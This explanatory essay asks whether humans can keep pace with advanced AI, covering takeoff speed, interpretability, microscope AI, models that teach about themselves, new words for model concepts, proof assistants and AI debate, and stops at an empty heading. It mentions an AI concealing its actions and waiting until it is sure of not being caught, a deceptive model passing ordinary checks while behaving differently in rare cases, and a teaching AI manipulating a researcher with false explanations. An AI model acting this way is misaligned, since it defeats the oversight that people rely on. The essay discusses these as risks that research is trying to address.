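# Can humans keep pace with advanced AI by learning from it, inspecting its internals and reasoning together?

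## What it would mean for humans to keep pace

Keeping pace with AI means that humans retain enough knowledge, judgement and control as AI systems improve. These systems now match or beat human experts at a growing range of work, including parts of scientific research. Some researchers think people can keep up by learning from the systems, examining the computations inside them, and working out together what the results mean. Others think humans only need to be able to check what AI produces, and still others expect humans to fall behind whatever they do.

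Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "keep pace", which can mean knowing what AI knows, judging whether its work and conduct are acceptable, or deciding what happens. People can succeed at one of these and still fail at the others.

### Knowing, judging and deciding

Suppose an AI system designs a drug for a disease with no effective treatment. In clinical trials, patients recover with only mild side effects. A regulator can then judge the drug acceptable, and a health ministry can decide whether to buy it and who gets it first, even though nobody can explain why it works. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one.

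Alternatively, the system might explain the mechanism so well that pharmacologists come to know everything it knows about the molecule, but they have no say in the drug's production or pricing because the manufacturer has handed both to automated systems that no longer wait for anyone's approval. Or a minister might keep the legal power to refuse the drug but have to decide without being able to tell a sound trial from a doctored one.

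*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) makes a similar division. It begins with an imagined oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never explains why. It then splits human understanding into comprehension (people can explain a claim and its limits), critical assessment (people can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (the community keeps the skills to continue doing both without depending on one AI system). Human direction, meaning the choice of which questions matter and what the answers mean for people, is a separate requirement. Comprehension corresponds to knowing, critical assessment to judging, and direction to deciding. Capability retention concerns whether these abilities last, since a generation that has them may fail to pass them on.

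They also distinguish a verified finding, which has passed checks that the field accepts, from an understood one, which people can explain, defend and contest. The imaginary drug is verified after its trials but may not be understood for decades. The same may be true of many of the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 with machine-checkable proofs. On this account, society can use such findings as long as it labels them honestly and keeps trying to explain them.

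Whether people can keep judging for long without understanding the subject is more contested. Heidari and Mohseni argue that an AI's record of accuracy in familiar areas does not guarantee that it will be accurate in new ones or that it pursues human ends. Confirming either requires a check that does not rely wholly on the systems being examined, which for now means people who understand the subject. Someone who trusts mechanical checks more will find this less persuasive. The drug trial is an independent check that works without anyone knowing the mechanism, though only for the outcomes it measures.

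To keep pace, humans also need to understand AI systems well enough to decide whether they are safe to use. Developers of advanced AI increasingly justify a release with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. A good safety case used to show that somebody understood the system, because nobody could have written it otherwise. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that it is becoming weaker evidence of understanding, since teams now work under time pressure and AI can draft documents that look coherent without any human grasping them. They propose that decision-makers state in writing why their own understanding is sufficient, give evidence that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and list what they do not understand and whether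 it matters. The team has worked through two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company adopting an AI coding agent, but has not yet tried the tests on decision-makers to see whether the tests detect understanding.

Part of the value of a decision lies in who makes it, so even a perfectly informed official would not be enough. Heidari and Mohseni use the example of an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens having deliberated and voted. On this view, humans could lose their role in making decisions even if every decision turned out well. Someone who cares only about outcomes would not count that as a loss.

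### Speed and continuity

How hard it is to keep pace depends on how AI improves. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Descriptions of takeoff differ on its speed (how long it lasts) and its continuity (whether progress stays on its earlier trend or jumps far above it).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the usual categories of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, finds the start and end points in that definition hard to pin down. She prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human rate, would happen in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI that improves AI will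 reach vastly superhuman ability within months, and that technologies that would have taken humans centuries will follow in months, weeks or days. Those who expect a slow takeoff think the feedback loop also needs automated factories and hardware, so the change will take years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster research.

The standard measure of continuity comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) counts how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrive in one step. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200 new units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years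 moderate and anything above that large. It examined 38 trends chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. Fifteen had a large jump, and in 12 of those a large jump also clearly broke with the past trend. Because of how the trends were chosen, these shares are roughly an upper bound for technology in general.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its strength, and that the bombs of 1945 were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. In other cases, whether progress looks sudden depends on what is measured. Aeroplanes improved step by step after 1903 but could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so. The record crossing speed then jumped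 to about four times that of the fastest liners, although aeroplanes themselves had not improved so suddenly. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was some 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on the accelerating curve that warships had been following.

The best-known test in debates about AI uses the world economy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one, and so on. Even the four-year doubling in a "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than the world economy as a whole has ever grown. AI Impacts' *Precedents for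 economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applied the rule to estimates of past world output and found only two apparent exceptions, both before 3,000 BC, where the data are very sparse.

A takeoff can pass this test and still take people by surprise. The arithmetic in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. With human output fixed at 1, the years around the first one-year doubling look like this:

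| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

Output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and any ordinary growth in the human part completes the doubling, so this counts as slow. But by year 2 the economy has grown by only about a tenth.

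The same calculation shows why a fast takeoff need not be discontinuous. If AI output grows tenfold each year instead of threefold, total output doubles within a year once AI output reaches an eighth of human output. Over the four years before that point, AI adds only about 12 per cent to the economy, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test and counts as fast. Yet AI output follows a steady exponential curve throughout, without ever jumping above its trend. Cotra makes the same point about the fast scenario, in which AI abilities would improve rapidly but smoothly even though people outside the AI companies would see physical technology advance suddenly. Christiano's word "slow" has caused enough confusion that one essay is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The essay weakly predicts that a smooth takeoff would be quicker in calendar time.

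Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could overtake humans abruptly, rejects world output as a measure of its progress. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an exchange about the 2018 essay, Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ends, because regulation and slow adoption keep weaker systems from affecting the statistics. Christiano argues that incredibly powerful AI will follow AI that is merely very powerful and has already changed the world. Yudkowsky grants that there will be precursors but denies that a system with 95 per cent of the technology must have anything like 95 per cent of the effect. In one of his examples, an AI able to hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would hold back for fear of discovery, while one certain of hiding everything would act. A small, continuous gain in ability could therefore produce a complete change in behaviour.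 If that is right, good behaviour by weaker systems is poor evidence about their successors, and humans would find it harder to judge AI even without a jump in capability.

The pace of change alone puts the most strain on decision-making. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 are compressed into ten years. In it, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose a reply to the Soviet ultimatum. But people cannot think, learn or confer ten times faster, so the paper suggests a closer comparison is a century of ordinary length in which humans are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help a good deal, but the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast people could decide.

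### Why nobody can simply read a neural network

People who cannot follow an AI's output might try to examine how it works instead, but they cannot explain its behaviour by reading its code, as they could with ordinary software. A programmer who wants to know why a payroll program deducted too much tax can find the line that sets the rate and correct it. Current AI systems are neural networks. Their programmers write only a general scheme for combining numbers and a procedure for training it, and the behaviour comes from the numbers set during training.

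Those learned numbers are the weights. During training the network processes a vast quantity of examples, and after each batch the procedure measures the error in the output and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made it smaller. In a typical chatbot the weights then stay fixed while people use it. When a question comes in, the system converts the words into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are the activations. In a simple network each one comes from a formula such as

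*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*'s are activations from the layer before, the *w*'s are weights, *b* is one more learned number, and *f* is a fixed rule, for instance "replace anything negative with zero". Weights and activations together are the model's internals.

A model's developer can print out every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labeled. No single weight holds a fact such as the tax rate. An idea is usually spread over many activations, each of which usually plays a part in many other ideas, so even a complete printout doesn't explain the model's answer. Interpretability research tries to explain it by examining the internals. For example, researchers might look for a pattern of activations that appears whenever a certain subject comes up, then alter the pattern and see whether the model's answers change.

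Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This appeals to supervisors because anyone can read it. But the network produces this text by the same arithmetic as the answer, and it can do part of its work in the activations without writing it down, so reading the chain of thought is no substitute for reading the internals.

Earlier AI systems were easier to understand. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, trained when researchers built systems as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node stands for a definite thing, such as a disease or a symptom, and each link for a probability connecting them. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *flourishing in the age of ai*, Horvitz said that "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing" then, and that the power of the deep networks that followed surprised him.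 In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) observed that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than the understanding of their underlying principles. In June 2026, Horvitz and the computer scientist Robert West warned that human understanding is lagging behind what AI can do.

People now lag behind AI in two ways. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* distinguishes AI whose inner workings people cannot follow from AI whose outputs they cannot follow, and notes that AI systems have already designed computer chips too complex for human engineers to understand. A network whose inner workings people cannot follow may still produce a bridge design that any structural engineer can check. But when engineers cannot understand the design either, people can no longer oversee the AI by checking its work, which is an older and easier method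 than inspecting its internals.

### Teaching, inspection and collective discourse

The proposals for closing the gap follow three routes. In teaching, AI systems explain what they have learned at a level and pace that suit the learner, mainly to help people know more. In inspection, researchers examine a system's internals. This matters most for judging, because it could reveal a fault that the system's own explanations leave out, though researchers also hope to extract new knowledge this way. In collective discourse, people pool what they have each understood through argument, review and shared tools. This helps with deciding as well as knowing, since public decisions need reasons that others can examine. No one person has to understand everything for this to work. Heidari and Mohseni accept that a group can understand something that no member fully grasps, just as scientists have always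 relied on colleagues in other specialities. But they require each piece to be understood by humans whom others can question, because if everyone in a community assumes that someone else understands, it may be that no one does.

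## The case that AI can raise human understanding as it advances

Optimists point out that each generation of AI can make its users more capable before the next one arrives, so people will face advanced AI with more than today's knowledge and tools. Some apply this argument to society as a whole, while others have proposed specific methods for inspecting AI and learning from it.

### Meeting each system with help from the last

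Brian Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written largely in 2014, predicts a "soft takeoff", in which many parts of society adapt together as AI improves in small steps. Almost all past advances in AI were small, and companies release a product as soon as it is good enough to sell. Bostrom suggested that an AI might cross some threshold in reading ability and then absorb the whole internet at once. Tomasik replies that before any AI could read like a ten-year-old, another would have read like a six-year-old, and someone would already have used that one on the internet. Language models have developed roughly this way. Developers were training them on large amounts of web text when the models could barely write a coherent paragraph.

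Tomasik argues that if progress is gradual, AI will overtake humans in one field after another before it overtakes them in everything, and "these narrow-domain AIs will help humans respond quickly". For example, an AI that excels at war games could help generals plan a response to a rogue AI. Useful tools also spread, so by the time an AI could program almost as well as a person, ordinary programmers would already be using most of its abilities. Even if a government took over AI research and kept it secret, its own researchers would have nearly human-level tools to help them manage the next step. Tomasik compares imagining human-level AI in the present-day world to imagining a *Tyrannosaurus* in a modern city. He thinks this is a mistake because the world would already have changed by the time such an AI arrived.

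Tomasik's example of such a response comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a spiral of automated selling sent American share prices plunging within minutes. Both the selling and the response were too fast for people to follow. An automatic circuit breaker paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The example is better evidence that people can keep control than that they can keep up in knowledge. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation of the crash, but the circuit breaker worked without one because the exchange had decided in advance what to do if prices moved too violently. It also helped that the danger showed up in a single number and that a pause of a few seconds did little harm. An AI that slipped a subtle error into a drug trial would give no such signal.

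Tomasik concedes that even in a soft takeoff, humans would at some point be unable to follow the pace of AI thinking, and would have to hand power to AI systems they trusted or to faster digital copies of human minds. Tomasik also accepts that AI could cause global disruption well before it reached human level. On this argument, then, people have a period in which to prepare, and how much they gain from it depends on how much they can learn from the AI systems available at the time.

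### Reading knowledge out of a model

One proposal, called microscope AI, is to treat AI as a scientific instrument. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, confirmed that the account was accurate, but said that the idea owed a great deal to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen and that Nick Cammarata had coined the name.

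Developers first train a model purely to make predictions, such as predicting from medical records which patients will fall ill. To do this well, the model must pick up regularities in the data, possibly including some that no doctor has noticed. Researchers then examine its internals to identify those regularities. People use the new knowledge to decide what to do, and the model itself never acts. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* contrasts this with Google Translate, which gives its users a translation. A microscope would instead show linguists the knowledge of language that the program must contain to translate. In an earlier essay, Olah compared neural networks to telescopes, writing that "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars".

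The approach may also be safer. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Hubinger's post, argued that a microscope does not need to predict how its output will affect anyone, and that a system that makes no such predictions cannot plan to manipulate its readers. An agent has to predict the effects of what it does; a robot, for example, cannot vacuum a floor without predicting what its movements will do. Byrnes added that nobody yet knew whether any way of training a powerful model would be safe, even if its developers only meant to study it afterwards.

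Olah expected models to become easier to read as they improved, until they reached around human level. Weak models rely on muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and Olah had found clearer concepts in stronger image classifiers. Past human level, Olah expected models to become harder to read because their concepts, though still crisp, would be increasingly alien. Olah hoped that people could learn even these concepts, with growing effort, and would find them extremely useful. If that is right, a gradual takeoff would leave time to use microscopes, but a sudden one might take AI past the stage at which they work best.

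About a year after the post, Daniel Filan reviewed it and suggested Go as a test. Go programs had been stronger than any human for several years, and players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of who was winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals. Researchers have since extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. A case from medicine follows Olah's steps closely.

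The medical case comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a model of human DNA built by Prima Mente. According to *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the largest version has 7 billion weights and was trained on 1.9 trillion units of DNA data, including the chemical tags (methylation) that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood, with data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease, but nobody knew how the model distinguished people with the disease from those without it.

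Goodfire used a second, smaller network to separate the model's activations into concept vectors, which are directions in the activations that each correspond to an idea the model uses. Nine of them accounted for most of the model's success, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research on Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation. The researchers then discarded the large model, built a simple formula from eleven measurements of fragment length, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. Given one person with the disease and one without, the formula gave the higher score to the person with the disease about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 55 per cent for a similar formula based on methylation.

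The figure of 78 per cent comes from only 25 people, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 56 to 95 per cent. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected, since examining a model shows what it relies on but not whether that has anything to do with the disease. Examining this model has therefore produced a promising hypothesis, along with a formula that a doctor can read and other laboratories can test. The researchers recognised what they had found because biologists already measured fragment length and cancer researchers already used it as a warning sign.

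The obvious objection to microscope AI is that its users will lose to competitors who deploy agents. An agent can act on what it knows immediately, while a company using a microscope has to wait for people to find the knowledge, understand it and act. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah largely agreed with this, and placed more hope in using interpretability to check models for faults. It describes two ways microscope AI might still be used. The machine learning field might come to value understanding its models over beating benchmarks, or the leading group of developers might be so far ahead that it could use microscopes for some time without being overtaken. Neither looks easy to arrange, and the lead would have to last as long as people needed to extract and understand the model's knowledge.

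The objection is weaker in science and medicine. Doctors and regulators want to know why a blood test works, so a laboratory that can explain its test may do better than one that can't. Microscope AI could therefore be used alongside agents, but that would not slow the agents down or help people follow what they do.

### A model that teaches people about itself

Examining internals is slow partly because the model doesn't help the researcher. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, should teach people how the models work. "Agentic" here means that the model takes the initiative in teaching, not that it acts in the outside world.

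Their definition has three parts. The AI must help proactively, by offering explanations nobody asked for or suggesting what to look at next. The teaching must run over many turns of conversation, so that the person can ask questions and correct misunderstandings. And each side must build a mental model of the other. The person gradually learns to predict the AI, and the AI keeps track of what the person knows and has misunderstood. Otherwise the AI would have to guess what to explain, or explain everything at length.

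Kim and colleagues call the older methods "inspective". These treat the model as a passive object and usually produce something fixed, such as a diagram of the parts of a network that perform some task. Every reader gets the same diagram, whether or not they can follow it. A teacher can instead choose material just beyond what the student can manage alone, which is where the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought people learn best. Most interpretability researchers also use explanations for some other purpose, such as fixing a fault. Kim and colleagues make human understanding itself the goal, as a way of "ensuring we do not fall behind in understanding increasingly powerful models".

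Suppose a hospital uses a model to grade draft replies to patients, and a researcher wants to know what the model counts as a good reply. The researcher guesses that it rewards accuracy. The model infers from the conversation that the researcher has not considered style. Without being asked, it presents two replies with the same medical content, one plain and one gushing, and asks the researcher which it would grade higher. The researcher picks the plain one, but the model would grade the gushing one higher. The model then presents more pairs, some differing only in length and others only in warmth, until the researcher sees that warmth raises the grade and length does not.

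To find out whether the lesson worked, the researcher predicts the grades of fifty new replies and then has the model grade them. Kim and colleagues express this kind of test with a function

*c* = *f*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* is the input (the patient's question), *y* is the output (the reply) and *c* is the value of the concept (the grade). The student sees *x* and *y* and guesses *c*, and the share of correct guesses measures how well the student has learned the concept. In some cases nobody can look up the true value of *c*, as with a deep idea about chess strategy. The test is then whether the student gets better at the task, for instance by winning more games.

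In the hospital example, the researcher gains knowledge and can also judge better, because a hospital that learns its model rewards gushing replies may stop using it as a grader. But that example is imaginary, as are those in the paper, which is a proposal and reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues expect experiments to be difficult because the student's replies are part of the method. Testing it therefore requires people, who differ in what they know and how they learn. They suggest using other language models as stand-in students during development, though the final test would still need humans. They also accept that conversation is an inefficient way to reach a complete explanation and may miss important behaviour.

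### New words for a model's concepts

A model also needs words for the concepts it teaches people. Goodfire's researchers could use the existing term "fragment length", but a model may use many concepts that no human language has a word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and models therefore need to develop new words together.

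They start from the premise that humans and machines each have concepts that the other lacks, and that even concepts that seem shared may differ in detail. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in one of its networks that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Because the name is familiar, people may assume that the unit matches human ideas of sentiment. A new word would remind them that they still had to find out what the unit did. Words also work at a useful level of detail. "House" leaves out almost everything about any particular house, which is why people can use it so often and combine it with other words, as in "houseboat".

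Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections. One is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. They reply that this may have seemed true while AI was approaching human ability, but a system that can do things humans cannot will probably have concepts humans lack. Another is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express anything. They grant that it might, but say conversation would be very hard if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. A third is that a complete map of a network's parts would make new words unnecessary. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand how it works.

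The method adds a new word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word. Each training example pairs a request containing the word with two responses, one that fits the intended meaning and one that does not.

In one experiment, researchers asked Google's model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Adding a word trained to mean "varied" greatly improved its chances. That experiment taught the model a human concept. Another went in the opposite direction, using a new word for whatever responses Gemma itself rated as good. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote effusively, and when asked for an "extremely not good"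 one, it refused to help. Gemma rated the "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2, a modest difference.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked whether a model could explain its new words. They trained a small version of Gemma on words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples:

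share of gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

Next they asked Gemma twelve questions about what each new word meant, and a stronger model condensed the replies into an instruction. They also asked Gemma for one-word synonyms. To check these accounts, they replaced the new word with the instruction or the synonym and measured the effect on Gemma's answers.

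| Concept | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100 per cent mean that the model went further than its training examples. The descriptions mostly worked well, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words. One exception was the "like" word, because a reader would have learned very little from its description about what the word did.

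Some of the synonyms worked on the model but made no sense to people. "Lack" was one of Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the typical response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are good evidence that models can use ordinary words in ways people would not expect.

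The experiments are weaker evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, because the researchers chose all seven concepts and could already describe them in English. A further experiment used a concept much closer to the machine's own, namely responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigned a higher probability. The new word produced these responses about two-thirds of the time, compared with 28 per cent when the researchers only showed the model examples. A user could now ask for such responses without knowing what distinguished them, which gives people more control over the model without improving their understanding of it.

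For simple ideas, existing words may work as well as new ones. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the method on the model Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers closed 95.5 per cent of the gap, compared with 94.8 per cent for plain instructions. For answers suited to children, plain instructions did better, closing 86 per cent of the gap compared with 69 per cent for the new word. When the researchers used both new words together, the effect of the word for child-friendly answers fell to 23 per cent. The model also made up words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word.

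Combining words is possible with different training. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) trained words to give a model new skills, using examples that mixed each new skill with others the model already had. Words trained separately then worked together without further training. They also found that some ordinary words already invoke skills. Models did better on a logic puzzle when given the name of the operation, XOR, than when given a description of it, but the name of a rarer operation, XNOR, did not help. This supports the idea that, at least for a machine, one well-established word can help more than a sentence of explanation.

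Later research has mostly used new words to control models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Africa and Holmes (2026) tied bad behaviour to a new word during training and then removed the word. This worked for reckless advice but failed for sycophancy and harassment. None of these experiments tested the original claim that learning a new word would help a person understand the model better.

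### Whether to believe the teacher

A model that explains itself could mislead people without intending to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often do not know why they succeed or fail, much as native speakers produce correct sentences but struggle to state the rules of grammar. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation need not match the computation that produced the answer. It also points out that the result depends on the course of the conversation, so two researchers who asked different questions could get different accounts of the same model, and a third would find it hard to repeat either conversation. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a report at the end, so that people at least have a common document to check and dispute.

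People can catch many of a model's honest mistakes about itself by testing its explanations against its behaviour. If the hospital's model had wrongly said that it rewarded brevity, the researcher would have predicted the fifty grades badly and discovered the error. Hewitt and colleagues tested Gemma's descriptions in a similar way. But such tests cover only the cases people think to try. A deceptive model could behave as it had described in ordinary cases and differently in rare ones.

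An AI that teaches also lacks the safety feature that Byrnes valued in a microscope. To teach well, it has to predict how its words will affect the student, and that ability better equips it to manipulate. For example, it could use what it has learned about a researcher's misunderstandings to choose a false explanation the researcher would accept.

Kim and colleagues prefer inspecting a model's internals to relying on its own account when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. They also want people to learn as much as they can while most models still cooperate. They suggest combining inspection with the model's own account in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would alter a model's internals while it explained what was changing, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with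 evidence it did not control. Researchers would still depend on inspection, however, because they would need to understand the internals well enough to recognise a contradiction.

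## The case that checking AI's work is enough

Teaching and inspection are both meant to pass AI's knowledge on to people. Other researchers think people do not need most of that knowledge as long as they can reliably judge what AI produces. Similarly, shareholders could not do the work of a company's accountants, but an honest auditor can tell them whether the accounts are sound.

Research on this idea is called scalable oversight. Its methods let weaker judges supervise stronger AI, usually with help from other AI. People need good judgement to decide whether to accept a piece of work. Developers need it earlier, during training, when they reward a model for outputs that a judge approves. If the judge cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, training will favour whatever looks good.

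### Why checking can be easier than finding

Splitting 8,633 into prime factors by hand means trying one divisor after another, but confirming that the factors are 89 and 97 takes a single multiplication. Computer scientists use the name P for problems that a computer can solve quickly and NP for problems whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

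*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the same distinction to training AI. People can show a model how to do some tasks, but for others they can only recognise success. For example, nobody knows which motor commands make an oddly shaped robot do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one, and developers can train the robot on those judgements.

Some claims are no easier to check than to produce. A checker can confirm that a program contains a backdoor by looking at the line someone points to, but may have to search the whole program to confirm that it contains none. Many of the claims people would want to check also say that something is absent, for example that a drug has no serious side effects or that a plan has no hidden drawbacks. Mathematicians can prove such claims, but only those they can write in a formal language.

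### Proofs that nobody has read

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a formal proof. A person or an AI writes the theorem in the software's language, then looks for a proof by any method, including guesswork. The software expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps by one of a short list of rules.

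Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. A faulty search program or a deceptive AI may fail to find a proof, but a correct kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. The kernel is also small enough for experts to read in full, and programmers have written independent kernels that can recheck the same proofs.

Mathematicians had reason to want computer-checked proofs long before AI could prove much. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on enormous computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. The project finished in 2014 and removed the remaining doubt.

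People still have to read the theorem's formal statement. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the natural numbers have no negatives. A statement that uses subtraction may therefore mean something other than what a mathematician would assume, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it. For the machine-checked proofs of 2026, somebody had to know enough to judge whether the formal statements and definitions matched the famous problems, though this takes far less knowledge than following the proofs.

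Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper and until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, hopes to use this kind of checking on AI safety itself. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that a new research group called Resolution would have AI systems do much of its theoretical work, because a proof gives them a clear signal of success. Researchers would write a mathematical model of a superhuman AI and try to prove that a given method of oversight works on it. A proof assistant could verify the proof, but people would have to judge whether the model resembled any real AI.

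### Splitting a claim until a person can check it

Most answers cannot be formally proved. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method that uses a second AI to look for flaws in the first one's answer. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

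Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement could change the judge's mind, so the debate continues until one system has nothing to add that would change it. The judge never sees a full list of the attractions of Alaska and Bali, only one line of argument. Alice would lose by switching to Hawaii, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

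Similarly, a Go novice cannot tell whether a move by the program AlphaZero is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate reduces a large claim to a small one. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

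| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 for 9, 0 for 10 | 9 |

The judge confirms in each row that the two halves add up to the total, and at the end checks whether 9 is prime. It is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. Two true counts cannot add up to a false total, so at least one of the two counts is always wrong and Bob can point to it. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts at every split and Bob could not have won.

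Doubling the range adds only one row. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits, the judge would need 100 rows. The best direct method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. The same approach works for a long simulation in which each step fully determines the next. Alice states the result at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step.

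People would have to judge debates only during training, and afterwards the AI can answer without debating. Developers can also train another model to predict the judges' verdicts and let it decide most of the training debates, while people check a sample.

### What the 2018 theorem assumes

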